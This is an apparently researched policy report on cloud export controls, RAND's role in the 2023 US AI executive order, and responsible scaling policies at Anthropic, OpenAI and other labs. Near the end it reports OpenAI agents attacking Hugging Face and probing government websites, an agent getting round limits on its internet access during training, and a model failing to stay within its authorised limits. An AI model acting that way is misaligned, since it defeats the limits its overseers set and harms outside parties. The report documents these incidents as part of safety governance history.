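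The rule brings in know-your-customer (KYC) checks through the word "knows". BIS expects exporters to keep records of a data centre's checks on its own customers, including who owns those customers. If the data centre won't provide enough information, the exporter has to treat this as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

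The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the agency's measure of computing power, or about 750 Nvidia H100 chips according to The Vanguard's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so at 40% utilisation 750 of them would need more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ operations and a little over one year to reach 10²⁵. The rule therefore affects customers far too small to train a frontier model in a reasonable time. It also counts the hardware a customer can use at once, rather than the total operations performed, as Egan and Heim's threshold does.

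The rule's legal basis is shaky. The agency used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the user. The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) argues that the agency's earlier support for a bill to give it authority over remote access suggests it doubted it already had that authority. The agency now claims that the 2023 rules already covered some of these rentals, for example where a Chinese company uses more than half of a data centre's compute. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the agency's claims about past rentals contestable.

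That bill, the Remote Access Security Act, passed the House by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). It had not passed the Senate by mid-November. In early December, congressional leaders agreed to attach another bill, the AI Overwatch Act, to the annual defence bill. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that the act includes provisions against remote access by Chinese AI companies and would ban sales of the more advanced chips to China for at least 18 months. The version that Lau and colleagues describe would permanently ban both sales and remote access. Congress had not passed the defence bill when Eastland wrote.

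### Objections and replies

Critics of the 2023 plan warned that it could become a surveillance programme. Semafor's reporter shared the worry that fixed thresholds go out of date, and added that judging customers by what they were doing instead would require cloud companies to spy on them. Egan and Heim propose reviewing the threshold regularly to keep it current, and relying on billing records to avoid spying. Regular reviews are a good answer to the first problem. But Egan and Heim's signs of high risk also include internet addresses in a country of concern and large flows of data to or from one, so a provider would have to check more than billing records.

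Providers also have conflicts of interest. Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI, and the duty would require it to report on start-ups that rented its chips to compete with ChatGPT. Microsoft would already know how much compute a rival was buying, and its reports would go to the government, but the duty would also give it a reason to ask who owned the rival and what the rival was planning. Egan and Heim's limit on what providers have to ask reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

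The cost of customer checks is a reasonable concern, given the experience of banks. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on fighting financial crime in 2022. They expect a cloud scheme to cost far less, because few customers can afford a training run on the scale of GPT-4's, which they put at about $50 million, and few providers can host one. This argument becomes weaker as compute grows, and they expected the number of customers above the threshold to rise.

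If only the US requires these checks, customers who value privacy may move to foreign providers. A group of French experts told President Macron that the American plan threatened trade secrets and could "reinforce American dominance". Egan and Heim propose common standards among allies, modelled on the international body that sets rules against money laundering, and would keep the threat of withholding American chips in reserve. Allison and Triolo suggest that developers report to their own governments, which would share selected information, and that cloud companies only confirm that a report had been made. Foreign governments might find this easier to accept.

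Bank customers have long split large cash payments to stay under the $10,000 reporting limit, and a developer could likewise divide a training run among several accounts or providers. Egan and Heim reply that developers want one large, closely connected cluster, because training needs fast links between chips. Egan and Heim also want providers to compare customer lists, perhaps using cryptographic methods that reveal only the names they have in common, though competition law may hinder this. The argument about clusters is stronger today, but it holds only while training across scattered data centres remains inefficient.

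Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton researcher, raised a different objection, telling Semafor that the duty would miss facial recognition and other tools that have already done harm, because they need little compute. Egan and Heim concede this and say the threshold would also miss some models that raise concerns about biological and chemical weapons. They say that lowering it enough to include those models would give officials too many reports to handle, and they would leave those risks to other safeguards.

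### What Egan and Heim added

Egan and Heim were not the first to propose customer checks by cloud providers, and they don't claim to be. They credit the concept to Microsoft and other researchers, and cite an earlier article that Heim co-wrote on how Chinese firms were evading chip controls. They also recommend building on the 2021 order. The gap in the export rules was already public too, since a House bill of July 2023 was meant to stop Chinese firms from using controlled chips through the cloud.

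The matches with later policy are real but weak. Both their paper and the January 2024 proposal would require providers to identify beneficial owners, but banking rules do too, and a drafter could have taken the requirement from those. Both give the job to the Commerce Department, but Semafor had reported that part of the plan before the paper came out. Biden's order left out their most important extension, checks on American customers. In their account of the proposed rule, Allison and Triolo mention neither warning levels short of the threshold nor government-defined risk profiles.

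There is no clear evidence that either of them helped to draft the order. Ten days was very little time for a published paper to change the order, although officials may have seen a draft of the paper earlier. The White House was already considering the duty in September, and the Commerce Department could build on the 2021 order, so the new order would very probably have included some form of KYC without them.

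Their paper's main contribution was to turn a general call for KYC into a procedure that a provider could run mostly from records it already kept. It also made a case for leaving cloud access partly open to Chinese companies. They argued that a provider can cut off a cloud customer at any time, while a chip can't be recalled once it has left the country, and that a blanket ban would push China to build its own capacity. They proposed requiring licences only for companies on the Entity List, the US government's list of restricted foreign organisations. The November 2026 rule requires licences for large-scale service to any company headquartered in China, except for some systems that recommend products or content.

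## RAND and the 2023 US executive order

RAND staff helped the White House while it was drafting the October 2023 executive order, as a RAND spokesperson has acknowledged. How much of the text came from them is disputed. In the months before President Biden signed the order, two senior people at RAND also told Congress what they wanted, so their public requests can be compared with the order.

### From tracking chips to holding back models

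Jason Matheny, RAND's president, worked on technology and national security in Biden's White House until 2022. His testimony to a Senate committee on 8 March 2023, *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*, made eight suggestions but did not include a compute threshold. He asked officials to consider a regulatory framework for AI and tracking where high-performance computing hardware went and what people used it for.

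On 22 June 2023, in *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, Matheny (2023) asked the House science committee to make companies report large computing clusters, training runs and trained models. His examples were clusters of more than 1,000 AI chips, training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations and models with more than 100 billion parameters, or weights. *Frontier AI Regulation* suggested 10²⁶ the following month, so RAND published the figure first, though drafts of that paper may have circulated earlier.

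Matheny also wanted the government to use its contracts with cloud companies to promote safety testing. According to the transcript, the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he said these companies could be required to impose testing on anyone who trained a model on their machines. He compared this to the Common Rule, under which research organisations with federal contracts extend protections for human subjects to their partners. He wanted risk assessments before training and safety tests before release, but he did not ask for a power to block releases.

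Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist at RAND who had also recently left the White House, did ask for one. His 19 September testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott 2023), made six recommendations. He raised the cluster figure to 10,000 chips and added rules for companies that make DNA to order. He also wanted independent assessors to examine the largest models, much as the Federal Aviation Administration reviews rocket launches, so that any model that was not safe enough could be held back.

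Senators asked Alstott how this would work. In the transcript, *Advanced Technology* (Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, 2023), he describes the government giving models "a green light or a red light". He told Senator Romney that existing agencies could handle most uses of AI, but that none had clear authority over a system that would predictably get millions of people killed. He wanted Congress to create that authority and suggested giving it to a new independent agency or to the Department of Homeland Security, Commerce or Energy.

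### The six recommendations and the order

President Biden signed the order 41 days later. The table compares Alstott's recommendations with the White House's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023). All the matching provisions are in section 4, which covers safety and security.

| What Alstott recommended | What the order provided | Same or changed |
|---|---|---|
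| Operators of clusters with more than 10,000 advanced chips report them, secure them and check customers who run very large computations | Companies report the location and computing power of clusters above 10²⁰ operations a second; the Commerce Department proposes rules making cloud providers identify and report foreign customers | Changed: a threshold about ten times higher, checks on foreign customers only, and no security standard for clusters |
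| Developers protect models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations from theft and leaks | Developers report how they protect training runs and model weights, above 10²⁶ operations (10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences) | Same main figure, but a duty to report security measures replaces the duty to have them |
| Independent assessors examine those models before and during training and before release, and unsafe models can be held back | Developers report the results of red-team tests | Changed: no independent assessment and no release hold |
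| Companies and agencies get a safe harbor in which to share safety and security problems | No counterpart in the provisions on model testing, cloud services, critical infrastructure or biological threats | Absent from those provisions |
| Sellers of made-to-order DNA and of DNA-making machines check their customers | The White House science office writes a screening framework that includes customer checks; agencies make the researchers they fund buy from sellers who follow it | Similar aim, but a condition of federal funding replaces a general duty |
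| Sellers screen genetic material above a set length, such as 50 base pairs, for dangerous sequences | The same framework sets criteria for identifying dangerous sequences | Similar aim, but the order sets no length |

Alstott's threshold was a number of chips, while the order's was a cluster's maximum speed. If each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, a cluster at Alstott's threshold of 10,000 chips can perform 10¹⁹, a tenth of the order's threshold. At 40% utilisation, that cluster would need about 290 days to perform 10²⁶ operations, and a cluster at the order's threshold would need about 29 days. The 25,000-chip cluster from the earlier example, which would need 116 days, falls between the two thresholds, so its owner would have had to report it under Alstott's proposal but not under the order. A company training a model on it with 10²⁶ operations would still have had to report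 the model under the order.

The missing release hold is probably weak evidence of whether the drafters agreed with Alstott. The order's reporting duties relied on the president's power to demand information under the Defense Production Act. Alstott had told senators that nobody in government clearly had the power to stop a dangerous release, and a president can't create that power by executive order. The drafters still told the Department of Homeland Security to study how AI might help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and to recommend ways of regulating the training, release or use of models that could help.

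Matheny's June list matches the order's reporting duties more closely than Alstott's. Matheny wanted reports on clusters, training runs and trained models. The order required reports on clusters, on current and planned training, and on who owned and held the weights of finished models. Its definition of the models it covered included a parameter count of "at least tens of billions", while Matheny had suggested 100 billion as a trigger for reporting. These provisions imposed the duties directly on developers, rather than through cloud contracts as he had proposed.

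### What RAND wrote and what Senator Cruz claimed

In December 2023, Brendan Bordelon of Politico reported that RAND had played a key role in the order. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, then the senior Republican on the Senate's commerce committee, described Bordelon's findings in a letter to Matheny, published on 13 September 2024 (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). Cruz wrote that, according to Politico, RAND's senior information scientist (Alstott's job title) and other RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and had worked particularly on section 4. A RAND spokesperson said RAND had provided initial recommendations for some provisions. Cruz added that Matheny had openly acknowledged RAND's help days before the president signed the order.

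The two accounts are compatible, since staff who send officials a few paragraphs of proposed text are both making recommendations and supplying a draft. But the accounts differ on how much RAND contributed, and only dated drafts could show how much of its wording reached the final order.

Cruz's summary went further than Politico had, claiming that the order "captures all six of the policy recommendations" in Alstott's testimony. As evidence, he used a footnote to refer readers to the two documents for comparison. The table shows that the order addresses the subjects of five of the six recommendations but adopts none in full. Cruz is therefore nearly right if "captures" means covering the same subjects, but wrong if it means adoption. The order omitted the release hold, Alstott's most far-reaching request, and the provisions Cruz was attacking contain no counterpart to the safe harbor.

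Cruz had his own reasons for making RAND's role look large. In the same letter, he accused the administration of planning to censor speech through AI rules, and he objected to RAND's funders and to Matheny's seat on the trust that helps oversee Anthropic. But he also asked useful questions. He gave RAND until 27 September 2024 to explain its role in detail and name everyone who had worked on the order or advised the government about it. His party was in the minority, so he could not force RAND to answer. The spokesperson's reply to Politico is RAND's clearest public account of its role.

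Officials could learn RAND's views without a hearing because Matheny and Alstott had both recently been their colleagues. According to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), Matheny had also brought Ben Buchanan, a Georgetown professor, into the White House to work on AI policy. Buchanan told the paper that he "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". The Examiner concedes that a shared past employer does not prove that anyone was taking instructions.

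These connections make the September testimony weaker evidence than Cruz assumed. By then RAND staff may already have sent text to the White House or seen some of what officials were writing, so Alstott could have been telling senators about ideas already in the draft. Matheny's June testimony is better evidence of RAND's influence because it came more than four months before the signing, though he may have first heard some of the ideas in government.

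### Where else the provisions could have come from

The order's testing duties most likely came from the companies themselves. In July 2023, seven of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made voluntary commitments at the White House to test models before release and to protect unreleased weights. They promised to test for dangers including help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, the use of tools to control other systems, and self-replication. Until the government's standards agency wrote its own guidance, the order required developers to report any tests they had run for nearly the same dangers: biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools "to influence real or virtual events", and self-replication. None of RAND's three testimonies contains such a list.

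The White House was interested in red-teaming even before the commitments. At the June hearing where Matheny testified, Rumman Chowdhury, a Harvard fellow who had worked on AI ethics at Twitter, said she was helping to design a very large public red-teaming exercise with the White House's support. The House Science, Space, and Technology Committee also heard a lot about licensing AI systems, which the Democrat Zoe Lofgren called "very daunting". She preferred a register that would let the government oversee developers without requiring them to get permission first. The order's reporting duties are much closer to her register than to Alstott's release hold.

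Microsoft had called for customer checks, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked senators in May 2023 for an agency that would license the most capable models. A licence that the government can refuse is a kind of release hold, so Alstott was backing an idea that OpenAI had already proposed.

The cloud provisions build on President Trump's 2021 order and would probably have existed without RAND. RAND had asked for checks on anyone running a very large computation, including Americans, but the White House limited the provisions to the foreign customers that the 2021 order already covered.

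The evidence that RAND shaped the DNA provisions is no stronger. The order told the White House science office to draw on "existing United States Government guidance", so the government was already advising the industry on screening. Other witnesses at Alstott's hearing also raised the subject. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee that screening relied on lists of known pathogens and would miss a new one designed with AI. He wanted research into ways of recognising dangerous sequences not on any list. CSET's director, Dewey Murdick, thought that dangerous biological information was already easy to find, and that measures such as DNA screening probably mattered more than keeping that information out of chatbots.

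RAND has a better, though not exclusive, claim to the 10²⁶ figure. Matheny used it publicly four months before the order. He counted "operations", which is slightly closer to the order's "integer or floating-point operations" than the FLOP used in *Frontier AI Regulation*. But 10²⁶ was an obvious round number, so the drafters could have chosen it independently.

The requirement to report computing clusters is the provision most likely to have come from RAND, whose staff may have written substantial parts of section 4. It is in neither the July commitments nor the 2021 order. Matheny had raised hardware tracking in March, and he and Alstott both later asked for reports on clusters and gave example sizes. The order set the threshold far above either of their figures. Without RAND, President Biden would probably still have signed an order that required test reports from developers and checks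 on foreign cloud customers, but it might not have required cluster reports.

### After the revocation

In April 2024 Todd Helmus and Bilva Chandra wrote, in a RAND paper that Cruz quoted, that the order "could be overturned by a new president", and they urged Congress to consider more permanent legislation. When President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, Congress had not created the authority over releases that Alstott wanted.

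The revocation made RAND's influence on the order matter less, though it has no bearing on whether RAND had that influence. Access to the drafters gave RAND a quick way to shape federal policy, but a new president revoked the order on his first day. A statute would have been much more difficult to undo, although it would also have been harder to pass.

California's SB 53 adopted the order's 10²⁶ threshold. If RAND supplied that number, its influence has outlasted the order, which is no longer in force. SB 53 did not adopt the duty to report computing clusters, the part of the order most likely to have come from RAND.

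## If-then commitments in company policy

On 19 September 2023, Anthropic published a policy promising to hold back any model that tests showed had a dangerous ability unless certain safeguards were in place. The same day, Jeff Alstott of RAND asked senators to create a power to hold back unsafe AI models. ARC Evals described the general approach behind Anthropic's policy a week later, and by December 2025 twelve companies had published similar frameworks. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to hold back models.

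### The five parts

ARC Evals divided a good responsible scaling policy into limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability. Limits are the observations that would show it is, or may be, unsafe to make a model more capable. Protections are the measures a lab needs to contain the dangers it already faces, such as securing the model's weights against theft. Evaluation is the testing procedure, which has to catch warning signs early. Response covers whether the lab will pause if a model passes a limit before the protections are ready. Accountability covers how outsiders can check that the lab is keeping its commitments, and how the lab can change the policy without haste or secrecy.

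METR argued that if-then commitments could satisfy both people who want a moratorium on AI development and people who think it is too early to worry, because development would stop if tests found real dangers and would not slow down unnecessarily if there were none. This argument depends on the tests being accurate.

### From a test result to a safeguard

ARC Evals used biological weapons as an example. Someone with enough training in biology could probably build one already, and a future model might let untrained people do the same by walking them through laboratory procedures. A lab with such a model must not deploy it, even internally, unless it can make sure that users, including its own staff, can't get help with a weapon. The lab also needs enough security to stop anyone from stealing the weights and getting around the restrictions. Until it has that, it must guard the weights as well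 as it can and build no more models with this ability.

Anthropic (2023) turned the scheme into a procedure that sorts models into numbered AI safety levels (ASLs), loosely based on the American biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. A program that only plays chess is ASL-1. Anthropic put its best model of the time, Claude 2, at ASL-2. A model reaches ASL-3 if it substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or shows early signs of being able to replicate on its own.

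Anthropic designed its tests to trigger before a model becomes dangerous. It aimed for a sixfold gap between the two in "effective compute", a measure that counts better algorithms as extra training compute. It promised to run the tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch improvements made after training.

Suppose a model would become dangerous at 60 units of effective compute, and a sixfold buffer sets the alarm at 10. If Anthropic tests the model at 9.9 units, the alarm won't go off until the next test, at about 40, when the model is still about a third short of the danger point. The margin shrinks if the testers fail to bring out the model's full abilities. The fivefold to twentyfold gains from fine-tuning that Heim and Koessler cite would use up most or all of the buffer. Anthropic therefore promised to test with techniques close to the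 best it knew.

If the alarm goes off and the ASL-3 security measures are ready, Anthropic switches them on and continues training. Otherwise it pauses training and investigates:

- If the test was too cautious, Anthropic writes new tests and updates the policy before it resumes.
- If the model really is close to ASL-3, training stays paused until the security measures are in place.
- If the model is already past ASL-3, Anthropic locks down the weights at once, and its senior staff, including the chief executive, decide whether to delete them.

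Releasing an ASL-3 model takes more work, because world-class experts must first spend many dozens of hours on each topic trying and failing to extract dangerous help from the protected model. The earlier tests measure the model's underlying knowledge without its safety training, because a thief could easily remove that training.

The threshold for replication was a 50% success rate on a list of tasks, and a task counted as passed if the model completed it at least once in ten tries. A model with only a 10% chance on each try would pass a task about 65% of the time. Anthropic wanted this leniency because a model that succeeds occasionally can probably be improved until it succeeds often.

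Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, because it could not rule out that the model had reached the capability level for biological and similar weapons. The protections were ready, so Anthropic could meet its if-then commitment by applying them and did not have to pause.

### Who had the idea

In *Core views on AI safety*, posted on 8 March 2023, Anthropic said it planned to make "externally legible commitments" to develop models beyond a certain capability only if it could meet safety standards, and to let an independent organisation evaluate its models. It published its policy that September, a week before ARC Evals' explanation appeared.

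Anthropic gives ARC Evals much of the credit for its policy. It describes the policy's commitments as "in the spirit of" the framework that Paul Christiano and ARC Evals were developing, and the policy also mentions government proposals in the UK, EU and US. In the announcement, Anthropic credited ARC Evals with "originating and spearheading" the framework that inspired the policy. In prepared remarks for the Bletchley Park summit on 1 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the Alignment Research Center had "initially suggested" such policies (*Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*, 2023).

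The attribution is probably true, since companies don't often give away credit for something that makes them look responsible. It was also partly self-interested, because naming an outside designer helps a lab that wants the public to trust its promises.

Amodei claimed credit for the safety levels. He spent 10–20% of his time on the policy for three months and wrote several drafts from scratch, while a co-founder spent half their time on it. ARC Evals supplied the general structure and helped with the tests of whether a model could replicate itself. RAND researchers who were writing a report on protecting model weights advised on security.

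Anthropic would probably have published some commitment in 2023 without ARC Evals, because it had announced in March that it planned to. The Alignment Research Center, which worked with Anthropic on testing its models, may have influenced that plan. But the March post had no procedure for deciding when to stop, and ARC Evals most plausibly influenced that part of the eventual commitment.

### How the idea spread

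OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Both companies kept the if-then structure but changed the vocabulary. OpenAI's current version has two thresholds. A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them while it is still in development. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". A commenter on the LessWrong post *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit* judged both companies' early efforts weaker than Anthropic's, writing that OpenAI's security requirements seemed inadequate and that Google DeepMind had matched possible threats to security levels without committing to any of them.

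All three labs measure danger against a world without modern AI. OpenAI's biological threshold is based on how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. If labs compared a new model with their rivals' models instead, each small increase in capability would look harmless, however dangerous the whole field became.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (METR, 2024) compares these three frameworks, the only detailed ones published before the Seoul summit of May 2024, where sixteen companies promised to write one. The December 2025 edition covers twelve frameworks. The table lists its counts beside the parts of ARC Evals' scheme.

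| ARC Evals' part | Nearest element in METR's comparison | Frameworks with it, of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Protections | Security for model weights | 11 |
| Protections | Safeguards on deployment | 12 |
| Evaluation | Timing and frequency of tests | 9 |
| Evaluation | Tests that draw out a model's full ability | 7 |
| Response | Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
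| Response | Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Accountability | Internal or outside oversight | 12 |

All twelve companies in METR's comparison promise some kind of oversight, which is easy to promise, but fewer commit to the harder parts. Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA set no capability thresholds, so their frameworks are hardly if-then commitments, and nine is a fairer count than twelve. Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI give no conditions for halting development. METR records whether an element is present, not how strong it is, and it has some interest in a long list because it introduced the idea of if-then commitments. The comparison also predates Anthropic's change of February 2026.

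According to Williams and Freund's commentary on GovAI's blog, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. But the British government was also asking for such policies before the Bletchley summit, under the name "responsible capability scaling", which Anthropic welcomed in *Responsible Capability Scaling*. Later adopters had both a government's request and a competitor's example, and it is hard to say how much each mattered.

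### Karnofsky's paper

Holden Karnofsky had helped ARC Evals with the framing and language of its 2023 post. In September 2024 he argued for if-then commitments to a foreign-policy audience in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank. His main example was a model that could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. He presented if-then commitments as a way to prepare for such a model without slowing work on models without that ability.

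At Bletchley, Amodei had already described the safety levels as having an "if-then structure". Karnofsky's paper made the phrase a general name that wasn't tied to any one lab's policy and could apply to laws as well as company promises. He also acknowledged that a company that keeps a voluntary promise may fall behind one that never made it. He therefore suggested that early commitments could contain "escape clauses" that would let a company stop complying if someone who had made no such commitment came close to building a more capable model.

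Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and later joined the company. He led work on the version of its policy that relied on this argument about competition.

### Objections

The main public argument took place in October 2023 under *RSPs are pauses done right*, a post by Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the company's policy.

One commenter complained that the limits were vague, arguing that a good policy would name the tests and scores that would stop development and explain why the planned safeguards should work. Anthropic had instead promised to improve its security and put off defining ASL-4, the level at which models might escape human control. Anthropic argued that nobody can specify safeguards for systems that don't exist yet, and promised to define each level before training a model that reached the one below.

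Hubinger had a more technical reason for leaving gaps. Testers can find out fairly reliably whether a model could do something dangerous by training it to try, but nobody knows how to test reliably whether it would try. He wanted labs to leave an explicit blank for the most powerful models and fill it in once researchers understood well enough how models work internally. Another commenter replied that a lab that defines a level late will be tempted to choose a definition it can meet. Events have mostly supported this concern. Anthropic never clearly defined its ASL-4 standards, according to Williams and Freund, and removed the references to them in 2026.

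The policies also leave each lab to judge itself. Anthropic, for example, writes the tests, runs them and decides whether an alarm was false. Its 2023 policy required the board to approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside panel with no financial stake in the company, and required one staff member to report on compliance every quarter. Hubinger thought labs should commit to using an external auditor. These checks are only partial, because a board can tell whether staff followed the procedure more easily than whether a biology test was hard enough.

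One commenter also objected to the name "responsible scaling policy", writing that a "responsible fishing policy" assumes the fishing will continue. The commenter suggested dropping "scaling" from the title if labs wanted anyone to believe that scaling might stop. No one publicly gave a substantial answer, but none of the other eleven companies in METR's comparison uses the word in its title.

The last objection was that the policies would replace a pause. Hubinger argued that anyone who wants a pause must have some condition in mind for ending it, and should ask labs and governments to adopt that condition. He thought a pause without one was unrealistic for now. His critics replied that a pause becomes less realistic each time a respected safety group calls it unrealistic. They also disliked that ARC Evals had placed supporters of a moratorium at one extreme and itself in the sensible middle.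 When ARC Evals revised its post that month, it added that it did not consider conditional pauses a good substitute for an immediate, global and reliable pause.

### Version 3.0

METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.4 in July 2026. Version 2.0, from October 2024, still opened by describing the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards (Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2024). Version 3.0, from 24 February 2026, removed that language.

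Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. Version 3.1 of its policy (2026) argues that if one lab pauses while others carry on with weak safeguards, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful lab loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic admits that this situation has not yet arisen. It also argued that the old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would bring heavy burdens or a pause. Critics had already made this complaint about letting labs judge themselves.

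The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. If a model could help someone with a basic science degree make a known chemical or biological weapon, Anthropic will keep its ASL-3 protections. If a model could help an expert team make a far deadlier new one, Anthropic promises protections of about the same strength over a wider range of uses. For that case, it recommends much stricter protections across the industry, including security at roughly RAND's Security Level 4, which is meant to stop states from stealing the weights. In 2023, a commenter on Hubinger's post had proposed separate policies for a lab acting alone and for labs acting together, partly so that readers could see the difference between them.

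Anthropic widened its escape clause step by step. The 2023 version allowed looser rules only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Version 2.0 allowed them if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Version 3.0 makes the stricter measures a recommendation from the start. In a 2023 footnote about how to classify models, Anthropic had warned that if other companies' models pose a catastrophic risk, this "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to" do the same. It now formally considers comparisons with competitors in its decisions, although the board and the trust must approve any decision to proceed that relies partly on one.

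ARC Evals had itself allowed for such a clause in 2023, on the condition that a lab first exhaust other options, including intensive lobbying for regulation, and tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its scaling was no longer safe. Anthropic's new Risk Reports, due every three to six months, partly serve this purpose, because Anthropic must use them to explain why it went ahead and to assess the overall risk. Williams and Freund think the company should push harder for regulation if it believes its own argument.

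They were unhappy with the change at first but warmed to it, because they thought it better to be honest about constraints than to leave promises in place that nobody would follow. They had never thought a pause likely. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, also preferred open retreat to quiet evasion, but he read the new policy as giving up on hard commitments altogether. A reader commenting on Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) accepted that Karnofsky had been candid about escape clauses but objected that Anthropic employees had given a different impression in conversation.

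People still dispute how firm Anthropic's old promise to pause was. Anthropic wrote in its 2023 announcement that the system "implicitly" required a pause. But it also told the British government that the commitment to pause was perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect", so readers had good reason to consider it firm.

Chris Painter, then METR's policy director, had seen an early draft and concluded that Anthropic "believes it needs to shift into triage mode" because methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up, according to gu-log's blog post *Anthropic Tears Up Its Own Safety Promise* (2026). METR, which in 2023 had proposed rules for when a lab must stop, kept working with the company and by 2026 was checking its reasons for carrying on. In May METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's first Risk Report that deals with automated research, and METR's *Updates* lists two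 reviews of the August report. These reviews appear to go beyond Version 3.0 of the policy, which requires outside review only in narrow circumstances.

Of the five parts of a responsible scaling policy that ARC Evals set out, Anthropic has dropped the response, kept the limits, the tests and the protections it already had, and added to the accountability.

### OpenAI's "Critical" model and its pauses

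In its framework, OpenAI reserves "Critical" for abilities that open up a new route to severe harm with no ready precedent, and it requires safeguards during development for models that reach that level. On 7 August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached Critical in cybersecurity. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. On 1 September OpenAI designated Astra its first Critical model, according to its own *Path to Astra* (2026). Two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers, with the full cyber abilities reserved for a small group of testers. The framework prompted these steps, but OpenAI itself judged whether the safeguards were good enough.

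Incidents prompted the broader pauses. In July OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) describes the dispute over the investigation. On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its training, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. The concern about Astra, which became public that month, may have contributed. The cause of the September pause is clearer. An agent in a training run got round limits on its internet access on 20 September, and OpenAI stopped the run and then paused all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. The Associated Press linked the pause to agents that had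 probed US government websites over the summer.

The framework could hardly have triggered the September pause. According to METR's comparison, it covers three kinds of danger: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. The cybersecurity thresholds measure how good a model is at hacking, but an agent can get around a restriction without being especially good at hacking. By contrast, Google DeepMind's framework covers misalignment, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions.

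OpenAI later shelved the planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. A test result stopped a release, as ARC Evals had intended, but according to METR's comparison, OpenAI's framework had no threshold for whether a model stays within those limits.

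## From company frameworks to government agreements and state law

A lab can rewrite its framework at any time, as Anthropic did in February 2026. Governments began asking for these frameworks at about the time the first one appeared, and in 2025 California and New York passed laws requiring them. Officials mostly let the labs decide what the frameworks would contain.

### The British request

In September 2023 Michelle Donelan, the UK technology secretary, asked leading labs to set out their safety policies before the summit at Bletchley Park. According to the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, six companies did so on 27 October. The request covered nine areas, six of which matched the promises that companies had made at the White House in July. The first area, "responsible capability scaling", went beyond those promises.

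The UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a guide published the same day, uses the term for essentially the same if-then scheme as ARC Evals', including preparations to pause. It also recommends buffer thresholds like Anthropic's.

Officials added a larger role for governments, which companies would notify when a model reached a threshold and again before releasing it. The officials also wanted thresholds precise enough that observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had met them, though they conceded that tests were too immature to catch every risk this way. None of this was compulsory, and the guide "should not be read as government policy that must be enacted".

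In *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best*, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues scored the six replies against the guide's 42 practices. Anthropic got 82%, and Meta got the lowest score, 48%. Only Anthropic had published a scaling policy. OpenAI and Google DeepMind said they were preparing theirs, and Microsoft pointed to OpenAI's. The scores are a rough guide to how safely the companies were working, because they gave a minor practice as much weight as a promise to pause and measured what companies had written.

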